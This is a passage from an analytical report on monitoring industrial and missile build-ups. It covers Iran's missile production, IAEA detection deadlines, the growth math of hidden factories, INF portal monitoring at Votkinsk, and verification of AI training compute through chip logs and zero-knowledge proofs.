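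The way the war began also suggests aims beyond destroying missile plants. *Fury from the Skies*, a study by the French research institute Ifri, lists five declared objectives: regime change and the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme, ballistic missiles, navy and network of allied militias. In its view, the plan for victory was to bring down the government by killing its leaders, and the opening strikes did kill Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. A government worried only about missile plants could have bombed just the plants. Rubio's shorter list at the end of March may partly reflect what air strikes could still achieve once it was clear the regime would survive.

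Missile production probably mattered more to Israel than to the United States. Ynet reported before the war that Israeli defence officials saw the missiles as the more immediate danger, while American negotiators concentrated on the nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel, whose estimate was 240 a month, had already attacked missile plants as well as nuclear sites, while the United States, whose estimate was 50, had bombed only nuclear sites.

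The two motives are also hard to separate. Rubio argued that Iran was building missiles to deter any attack while it worked on a bomb. On that argument, the nuclear programme was the reason for a war, and the growth of the missile force was the reason to fight it soon, because every month of production would make an attack more dangerous for the attackers. Opportunity also mattered, since Israel had already wrecked much of Iran's air defence and mass protests had shaken the government in January. Missile production therefore explains the timing and the list of targets better than the decision to fight. The United States probably would not have gone to war over missile plants alone.

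### Capacity is not output

The highest estimates in all three cases assumed that the rival would build as much as it could. Germany had the yards to build faster but kept roughly to its published programme, and the Soviet Union used its missile factories for other missiles. Iran may have been short of chemicals. The feared number was about twice the actual number for German ships in April 1912, two to five times for Iranian missiles, and more than a hundred times for Soviet missiles.

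Yet ignoring capacity would also have been a mistake. The Pentagon's forecasts in the 1960s were too low because the Soviet Union had begun to use capacity it had earlier left idle. Capacity does not even set a ceiling on short-run output if a country has stockpiled components. Netanyahu and Hegseth concluded from Iran's ruined factories that its missile output must be zero, but Iran went on making missiles from stored parts.

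Evidence about the steps between the factory and the finished weapon was more useful than evidence about the factories themselves. In the Soviet case, photographs of launch sites settled how many long-range missiles had been deployed. For Iran, how long a rocket motor spends in its casting pit and the arrival of Chinese chemicals were better guides to missile production than the size of the plants or the amount of rubble. In 1909 the most accurate forecast was in the newspapers, but it came from Tirpitz, and British ministers could not check it.

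## How early monitoring must detect a build-up

A warning about a rival's build-up is useful only if it leaves time to act. Monitoring is early enough if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time the build-up needs to matter

The response is complete only when new weapons or other countermeasures are in place, so the last two delays can be long. In 1909 British ministers took roughly half a year after the Admiralty's reports to decide to build eight battleships. A PAC-3 interceptor ordered today arrives about two years later.

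Since the 1970s, American governments have used much the same test for whether a treaty is "adequately verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. They must be highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the risk. *SALT II*, a document in the CIA's archive, describes the worst case as a secret Soviet effort to develop weapons and suddenly deploy them in strategically significant numbers.

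In the 1980s, Reagan's officials wanted "effective" verification, which would catch even violations too small to matter militarily, because ignoring them was politically damaging. In practice, this standard was similar to one that covered only militarily significant violations. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force without some sign of it.

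Science alone cannot settle how much confidence in monitoring is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each government's number reflected how much doubt it would accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

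Prompt detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to lack either the weapons or the political will to respond to Soviet violations. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft says the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification.

### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

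The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified both the size of a violation and the time available to detect it. It measures size in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

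The deadlines for detection depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that they should roughly match this conversion time.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Oxides and other unused compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
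| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are looser than the test requires. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could finish the parts weeks before the next one, and even where the detection goal equals the conversion time, no time is left to decide or respond. On the other hand, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. The agency may also accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material, so the goals are "no longer universally applied", as *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* puts it.

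In Iran, inspectors have missed the one-month goal by well over a year. They lost access to the enrichment plants when Israel attacked in June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on 30 July the agency reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, more than ten significant quantities. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors still could not verify the stockpile 17 months after the attack, and that Iran refused to discuss their return while under threat of more attacks. The missed deadline was known within weeks, but that did not restore the inspectors' access.

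Detection deadlines for nuclear monitoring can stay the same from year to year because they depend mainly on chemistry and metalworking. The deadline for a self-amplifying industry would depend on its growth rate and would shorten if growth accelerated.

### A hidden plant

As an illustration, suppose a state secretly opens a plant that makes ten missiles a year, or 1 per cent of its rival's fixed arsenal of 1,000. Assume that the hidden force starts to matter when it reaches half the size of that arsenal, and that other factories supply the plant's new machines, so expanding the plant does not reduce its missile output.

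At constant output, the plant needs 50 years. If its output doubles every T years, the time it needs is

T × log₂(1 + 0.69 × F ÷ (r × T))

where F is the share of the rival's arsenal that matters (0.5) and r is the share the plant makes per year at the start (0.01). The table also shows how soon monitors must find the plant if deciding and responding take six months in all.

| Output of the plant | Time to reach 500 missiles | Latest time for detection | Hidden missiles by then |
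|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 years | 49.5 years | 495 |
| Doubles every year | 5.2 years | 4.7 years | 350 |
| Doubles every month | 8.7 months | 2.7 months | 7 |
| Doubles every week | 11 weeks | Before the plant opens | None |

With yearly doubling, the monitors have plenty of time, and the force they must find is large. With monthly doubling, they have less than three months to find a plant that has made seven missiles. With weekly doubling, even immediate detection is too late.

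Six months is also optimistic. If the government takes half a year to decide and two years to build its response, monitors have to find the yearly-doubling plant within about 2.7 years, when it has made fewer than 80 missiles. They could not find the monthly-doubling plant early enough.

### Why counting weapons warns late

Suppose analysts notice the hidden force only when it reaches 100 missiles, too many to dismiss as an error in their estimates. At constant output, the force takes ten years to reach 100 missiles and another 40 years to reach 500. If output doubles every year, it reaches 100 in three years and 500 about 2.2 years later. If output doubles every month, analysts have 2.3 months before the force reaches 500. If they watched the plant instead, and noticed when it had quadrupled in size, they would have 3.2 years left with yearly doubling or 6.7 months with monthly doubling.

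A state that built factories first and weapons later would give monitors who count weapons even less warning, since its first missile might appear only about 1.4 doubling times before its chosen date. Such a state could easily have obeyed the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but only on 31 December 2012. As the Congressional Research Service points out, neither side could violate the limit before that day.

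Old inspection records would lose their value too. By 2010 the United States worried less about hidden Russian missiles, partly because it had been counting Russia's missiles for 15 years, and any hidden before the counting began would have been ageing without proper maintenance. In an industry that doubles every year, half of the capacity is less than a year old and would not appear in records from a year ago.

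Monitors therefore have to watch capacity, and preferably the factories that produce it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that since February 2021 inspectors have had no access to Iran's workshops for making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. For more than four years after that, they could still measure the uranium but not track how many centrifuges Iran was building for use elsewhere. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

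### Forecasting errors

Watching capacity gives more warning than counting weapons, but analysts then have to predict what the capacity will become. Suppose they measure an industry twice, a year apart, and each measurement may be wrong by up to 10 per cent in either direction. If the industry really doubled in that year, their figures could imply a doubling time between 9 and 17 months. For the hidden plant, that range would put the date when it matters between 4.3 and 6.6 years after it opened.

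An error in estimating the industry's starting size stays the same in percentage terms as the industry grows, but an error in estimating its growth rate compounds. If analysts underestimate the growth rate by 10 per cent, then after five doublings the industry will be 1.4 times as large as they predicted, and after ten it will be twice as large as they predicted.

New measurements can correct the prediction, but a government has to plan for the date when its response will be ready. If that is six months away, the same 10 per cent error means that an industry doubling every year would be about 4 per cent larger than expected, and one doubling every month about 50 per cent larger. A cautious government would prepare for the larger figure, as Britain did in 1909, and would often build too much.

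### False alarms

Faster growth requires more frequent checks, and more checks produce more false alarms. Suppose each check on an industry with no hidden build-up has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. One check a year gives a false alarm every 20 years on average. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent, and with weekly checks it is 93 per cent. If a real hidden build-up occurred once in 50 years, monthly checks would produce about 30 false alarms for each real one.

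A false alarm can start a real arms race if the state that receives it responds by building up. The rival's monitors then correctly report new missiles or factories, and the rival may not believe that these are a response to a build-up it never began.

Waiting for a second alarm before acting would greatly reduce the risk of responding to a false one. If errors in successive checks were independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row during a year of monthly checks would be under 3 per cent. But errors are often not independent, and analysts who have mistaken a tractor factory for a missile plant will probably make the same mistake the following month. Waiting the extra month would also let the suspected industry grow by 6 per cent if it doubled every year, or by 100 per cent if it doubled every month.

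### What buys time

A slow step such as building a mine or a power station delays a build-up, but this does not necessarily help the defender, who may have to complete the same step to respond. If both sides need two years to build a missile, those two years delay the build-up and the response equally, so the defender gains no extra time.

The slow step helps if monitors can see it begin. A power station far larger than its region needs could reveal a build-up years before the factories it will supply. It also helps if the defender has a quicker response, such as dispersing its missiles or assembling new ones from stored parts. But the rival may see a large store of parts as preparation for a breakout.

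Requiring states to declare new plants earlier can give inspectors more warning. The IAEA's original rule normally required states to provide details of a new nuclear facility 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified rule requires those details as soon as the government decides to build. If construction takes two years, inspectors gain about a year and a half of warning. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021, the same month inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

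Governments can also decide faster if they agree in advance what they will do. Daley, who focuses mainly on limits on training advanced AI, proposes that the parties define a significant breach and its consequences beforehand. He wants a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, followed by graduated steps such as closer inspection or suspended access to markets. In his example, a monitor that detects forbidden training only after someone has finished and copied the AI model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

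Closer inspection is a good first response because a government can easily reverse it after a false alarm. An agreed military build-up would save just as much decision time, but a false alarm would then do much more harm.

### Large and small arsenals

A larger arsenal also gives its owner more time to detect a build-up, because a hidden force must grow larger before it matters. The table applies the hidden-plant formula to rivals with different numbers of missiles. In each case, the plant starts by producing ten missiles a year, and the threshold is half the rival's arsenal.

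| Rival's arsenal | Constant output | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 years | 8.4 years | 12 months |
| 1,000 | 50 years | 5.2 years | 8.7 months |
| 100 | 5 years | 2.2 years | 5.4 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 months | 2.4 months |

The left-hand column shows why Cold War monitoring could be imperfect and still good enough. A few dozen hidden missiles hardly mattered to a country with thousands of weapons, but would matter enormously to one with ten. Deep disarmament therefore requires much better monitoring than modest reductions do. *Nanotechnology and International Security* similarly argues that, with molecular manufacturing, an armed peace at low levels might be impossible without strong arms control and "highly intrusive verification provisions".

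A large arsenal gives a country less extra time to detect a build-up when production grows fast. With monthly doubling, a country with 10,000 missiles has less than ten months more than a country with ten. Protecting the weapons may add more time than building more of them, at least if a rival would have to destroy them to win. If 1,000 missiles are hidden so well that an attacker needs ten weapons for each one, the attacker's hidden plant has to make 10,000 weapons instead of 500. That takes 9.4 years with yearly doubling and 13 months with monthly doubling.

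Disarmament need not shorten the warning if states reduce their capacity along with their weapons. The formula depends on the ratio between the rival's arsenal and the plant's initial output. If the rival has only ten missiles but the hidden plant starts at one missile every ten years, the build-up again takes 5.2 years with yearly doubling. A world in which no state can race might therefore be quite stable if acquiring the ability would take a long time and others would notice, because states would have more time to calm down.

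But the ability to race can also discourage cheating. The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that even total disarmament would not end deterrence, because countries could still threaten to rearm. Suppose two states have equal industries that can grow at the same rate. If one starts growing secretly, the other can keep the cheat's lead in capacity below 1.5 to 1 by starting within 0.58 doubling times. If industry doubles every year, that allows seven months, and a well-prepared government might respond in that time. Monthly doubling allows about 18 days and weekly doubling about four, so at those speeds a state could not rely on responding in time.

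Giving up the ability to race is therefore most attractive when growth would be very fast, as with molecular manufacturing, and it would be easiest before anyone had the machines. With robots and ordinary factories, states that gave it up would lose much of the wealth this industry could produce. States that kept such an industry would have to rely on noticing when a rival starts converting civilian plants to weapons production, and on the time the conversion takes.

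## Why factories are harder to verify than weapons

A satellite can photograph a rival's new factory, but the photograph may not show whether the factory makes tractors or missiles. An inspector inside could tell what it was making that day, but might also learn how to bomb the plant or copy its machines. Cold War treaties mostly avoided both problems by limiting missiles in silos, which are distinctive and stand apart from ordinary industry.

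### Telling military from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, describe these problems with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how the state makes it, where the state puts it and how quickly civilian equipment could become military. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need closer access when distinguishability is low, but that access is riskier when integration is high, because an inspector checking one thing also sees many others.

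They compared 24 kinds of weapon technology, from early firearms to cyber weapons. States could usually agree if at least one variable was favourable. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so governments have let inspectors in. Shipyards are common, but a battleship is easy to recognise, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Where both variables were unfavourable, almost every attempt failed. The one exception, the treaty banning biological weapons, has no inspection system. As Daley points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

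A technology can become easier to control. In 1964 an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both the rockets and the missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) instead attributes this change to better satellites. The satellites and the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets probably both helped.

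| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Spread through the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy since about 1970 | Narrow |
| Uranium enrichment | Hard | Narrow |
| Warships | Easy | Wide |
| Biotechnology | Hard | Wide |
| 3D printing | Hard | Wide and growing |
| AI data centres | Easy to find the building, hard to know what it computes | Wide |
| General-purpose robot factories | Hard, except at a few specialised steps | Potentially almost everything |

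3D printers build objects in layers from a digital file. In a conventional plant, an inspector can often guess the product from the moulds and special tools, but a printer needs neither. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, notes that digitised manufacturing can support practically any weapon that needs precision parts. Export controls mostly work by stopping listed goods at a border, so they don't stop a design file sent by email. A printer could, however, keep a record of every file it runs, which would help inspectors if they could trust the record.

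A factory full of general-purpose robots would have the same problem on a larger scale. It might assemble pumps one week and missile bodies the next, with no change to the building. But some steps in making a weapon would still need specialised facilities. Solid rocket motors have to harden in casting pits, and warheads have to be filled with explosive, usually at isolated sites with earth banks to contain a blast. A robot factory is therefore easier to classify when it makes propellant or warheads than when it makes bodies, engines or electronics.

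No historical case directly tests whether states would accept limits on such factories. Vaynman and Volpe left methods of production out of their comparison. They expected most such methods to score badly on both variables, but also thought states had had little reason to limit them. Fear of a self-amplifying industry could give states a reason, though it would not make the factories any easier to tell apart.

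### The price of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman reason that because arms races are expensive, two rivals should be able to agree on whatever balance of power a race would produce and save the money. People usually blame fear of secret cheating when rivals fail to agree, but a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so often refuse.

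In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the promise holds when

(p + q(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

where p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before the next monitoring report, q is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is what the deal saves the two states, G is what successful arming would gain compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the attempt either succeeds or comes to light. The right side is the temptation.

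Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding between reports, monitors need to catch only 11 per cent of the attempts that don't. If the chance is 10 per cent, they need to catch 33 per cent, and if it is 15 per cent, 59 per cent. A state therefore has to watch its rival's factories more closely if they can be converted quickly.

Inspectors who look closely enough to tell whether a state is arming may also learn where its weak points are, which would improve the rival's prospects in a war. The deal then holds only if the rival prefers keeping it to attacking with what it has learned. Inspectors therefore need enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather attack. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

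According to the model, a deal would always be possible without this trade-off, however tempting it was to cheat. But the model assumes that a state can arm only a little between reports, which is much more realistic for a shipyard than for an industry that doubles every week.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how the trade-off can mislead both sides. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he went on obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman find much stronger evidence, including captured recordings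 of his meetings, that he resisted because he feared a coup than that he wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons, as many analysts have thought.

The aircraft industry between the world wars is a closer parallel to robot factories. The great powers limited their battleships but never their air forces, because commercial aircraft plants could quickly switch to making bombers. The United States ruled out limits on military aircraft, arguing that nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Inspections could have helped, and the Allies had run strict ones in defeated Germany. Britain refused inspections at home, partly because they would have exposed how little war material it had. The minister in charge of the navy called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

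Coe and Vaynman also examined several Cold War negotiations and calculated that the arms races in all their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. This makes the trade-off important, but it does not mean the trade-off caused all that spending. They chose their cases for variety, and states had other reasons to arm in each.

Inspectors would need extensive access to verify a factory that can change products by loading new software. One visit would show only what the plant made that day, so they would need to return often, or see the machines' programs, the parts in the warehouse and the goods going out. With that access, they could work out which suppliers the plant depended on, which machine would stop it if it broke, and how fast it could switch to weapons in a war. The bombing of Iran's missile industry shows how valuable this information is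 to an attacker, because the planners of the bombing looked for such bottlenecks. If hundreds of plants used the same robots, a weakness that inspectors found in one would exist in the others.

In a self-amplifying industry, the most valuable secret might be how the factories copy themselves. An inspector who learned this could help a slower rival grow just as fast. The leading state would therefore have good reason to refuse inspections, even if it had no plans to make weapons.

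States could avoid having to tell civilian production from military production by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which outsiders could have checked without entering a plant. Nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries to limit tanks. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such deals, whose main cost is the civilian wealth that both sides forgo.

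### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The best precedent for monitoring a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time in almost any missile-related facility. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually decided they could not accept it either, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in American plants. In the second round of talks, the two sides settled for watching the gates of one plant in each country.

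Before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ever opened an arms plant to round-the-clock inspection, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of the official American history of the treaty. From July 1988, each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the fence and examine large vehicles leaving the plant, but they could not go inside.

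The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the history, the two missiles had much the same first stage and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. But the second stage of an SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of an SS-25 was 3.07 metres. To detect this 20-centimetre difference, the inspectors weighed and measured each wagon large enough to hold a banned missile, then X-rayed it. The X-ray showed the length and diameter of the stage but not the rest of the design.

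The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year and look inside. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented number) and the inspectors chose eight at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a banned missile if there were only one, and a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one if there were ten, so a large violation would have been risky even without the X-ray.

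The X-ray scanner took nearly 21 months to come into use, and it caused the worst dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of its tapes, the safety of the X-rays and the rules for operating it. On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The wagon sat under American guard until 9 March, when the Soviets opened the missile's canister for inspection and then took the wagon away. Two more wagons left unscanned the same day. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month the scanner was working under new procedures.

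Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States offered it for inspection mainly so that both sides would have equal rights. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered or left each week, but only those big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across) had to stop at the measuring area. The inspectors checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. Monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

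Nobody seems to have kept a full account of the cost. The General Accounting Office's *Arms Control* (1991) found that agencies did not always record treaty spending separately and left out the pay of full-time military staff. Apartments for the 30 Soviet inspectors in Utah cost $1.6 million. For the larger START treaty, the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) forecast initial costs of $410 million to $1.83 billion, then $100 million to $390 million a year. The office named continuous monitoring of plants as one reason for the high figure. It still expected START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe to save at least $9 billion a year together.

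*The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) reports that later negotiators lost interest in monitoring factory gates as they realised how much it cost for what it achieved. It adds that on-site inspection as a whole cost less than forecast.

Monitoring worked at Votkinsk because the missiles were so large. Every missile had to leave by rail through a known exit, and the inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. The Soviet Union could still have assembled missiles somewhere else, but both sides had such large arsenals that they could accept the risk of a few unnoticed violations.

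Any van at a plant making small drones could hold hundreds of drones, so inspectors would have to open nearly every van. There would also be far more plants to watch. Posting 30 inspectors at each of 10,000 factories would take 300,000 people, or 2.4 million after the industry had doubled three times. Cameras and robots could do much of the work, but the host country would have to allow a rival's machines at the gates of most of its factories, and the machines still could not measure spare capacity.

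### What a growing industry can hardly hide

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an industry's growth without entering a factory. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. Doubling that with solar farms that produce an average of 10 watts per square metre of land would take 50,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Slovakia, and the farms would be visible in satellite images. Factories also turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which infrared cameras can detect.

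| Sign of growth | What outsiders can learn from it | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | How much industry is running | What the industry makes, or how much its efficiency has improved |
| Waste heat | Which buildings are active, including at night | The product, or activity that underground or river cooling conceals |
| Ore and metal | How fast the stock of machinery could be growing | Whether the metal goes into tractors or missiles |
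| Advanced chips | The most computing a country could do | What it computes, or how many robots run on simpler chips |
| Construction | Where a plant is, how big it is and when work began | What a general-purpose building is for |

These signs are most informative together. A country might say it built a new power station to meet demand in hot summers, but it would be harder to explain new power stations, smelters, ports and factory roofs appearing in the same two years. Monitors could therefore probably tell whether a large economy was doubling every year, though perhaps not at the start, when the fastest-growing sectors are still small.

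Inspectors tracking a country's steel and electricity consumption would learn much less about its weapons than about its factories. A Tomahawk cruise missile weighs about 1.5 tonnes with its booster, roughly as much as a car. Ten thousand of them would contain less material than American vehicle plants use in a day. No estimate of national steel or electricity consumption is accurate enough to show such a small share going into missiles.

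Counting chips helps inspectors monitor data centres, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and data centres need thousands of them in one place. It helps less with factory robots, many of which can run on ordinary chips that dozens of firms make. Chips are also small enough to smuggle, unlike power stations.

### How better monitoring becomes better spying

New sensors and AI can get more information from these signs, which might let states check one another without sending inspectors. Daley accepts this but argues that the same tools also uncover more secrets. His main example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two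 did not match.

Even a summary of those records could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and reports of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined this information with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and research papers might work out when a new model was due, or how much computing the government could seize in an emergency. A country that handed over harmless-looking records today would also have to consider what a rival's AI could find in them in five years.

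Daley thinks fear of spying can create a vicious circle. A state that fears spying holds back data, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up this cycle because it makes every piece of data more revealing.

Factory monitoring could create the same problem. A daily record of each plant's electricity use would help inspectors check industrial growth, but it would also show an attacker which substations to bomb. This problem is not inevitable. At Votkinsk, the two governments avoided it by asking for less access. Satellites also reveal some of this information whether or not there is a treaty, so some secrecy is already lost.

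One possible solution is a neutral inspectorate that could look at everything but report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep spies out, and the inspectors in Iraq had failed to keep them out.

### Revealing only the answer

States could use equipment that gives inspectors only the answer to an agreed question, instead of trusting them to forget what they have seen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a simple example from the INF Treaty, besides the X-ray. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so experts built a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted, without inspectors needing to see a warhead.

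A stricter design would keep even the neutron count from the inspectors. Electronics would compare it with an agreed value and light a green or red lamp. Both sides would then have to trust the electronics. The host would worry that the electronics secretly stored or transmitted the measurements, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged them to show green.

For AI computing, the parties could agree to check whether any training run had exceeded a set amount of computation. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run that reached the limit in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. A data centre with only 10,000 would need more than nine months. Counting chips therefore provides a rough check before anyone looks at the records.

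The records could stay secret. Each chip would sign a log of its work, and the operator would publish a short digital fingerprint of all the logs, which would no longer match if anyone altered a log. The operator would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A checker would learn that the logs matched the fingerprint and that no run in them had passed the limit, but not what the chips had been working on.

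The proof would cover only the chips on the list, so it could not reveal a hidden data centre. It would also be worthless if the owner had altered the chips to sign false logs. A state could also split one large run among several companies or countries, or find a more efficient training method that produced a more capable system within the limit. Daley adds that some models now improve by doing more computing when they answer questions, without a new training run.

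Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. If a monitor could choose any number and ask whether a total was above it, ten such questions could narrow the total to about a thousandth of its possible range. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

In August 2026 these methods were still far from use in a treaty. Daley reports that researchers had measured and reduced the leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it "conjecture" that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a determined state, which nobody had shown. Fujimoto and Benz are also doubtful about checking what an AI system might do, as opposed to how much computing went into it, because they know of no physical measurement comparable to counting neutrons. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban spent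 two decades on it before governments agreed on the treaty, long enough for an industry that doubled every year to grow a millionfold.

Factories would be harder to verify than data centres in one important respect, because manufacturing has no common unit to count. Computing is measured in operations, so a treaty can set a limit and a machine can add up the total. A machine tool could sign a record of every part it cut, and a proof could show that none of them matched a list of forbidden designs, but an engineer could evade the list by changing a forbidden part slightly or making it in two halves. A broader rule, such as a ban on all metal tubes of a certain width, would cover water pipes as well as rocket bodies.

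Checks on finished products are therefore more promising. A scanner at a factory gate could compare the shape and weight of each large object with those of known missiles and report only a match. The Americans did something close to this at Votkinsk. The method could work for ballistic missiles, large cruise missiles and perhaps interceptors, but it would not work for a small drone whose motors, batteries and frame are shipped from different plants in ordinary boxes and assembled in a workshop near the front.

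## Proposals for keeping such a race stable

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how many nuclear weapons the United States, Russia or China may have. New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the old limits while the two countries negotiated new ones. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that negotiations had still not begun by late September and that the Russian government was complaining about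 the delay.

The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. According to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), the leaders' other commitments concerned UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

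None of this would restrict factories. Kimball wants the three countries, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and stop adding warheads to existing missiles and bombers, which would also leave their industries free to grow. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which all five have joined, did require members to destroy or convert plants built for chemical weapons, and it lets inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories. Governments have talked since the 1990s about a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for bombs, but have made little progress. Both treaties concern particular materials, and neither would limit productive capacity in general.

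Most ideas for stabilising a race between factories come from outside government. An arrangement to do this has to let rivals notice a breach in time and leave neither side much to gain by starting first. Somebody has to enforce it, and it has to last even if one side's industry grows faster.

### Limits on mass production, agreed in peacetime

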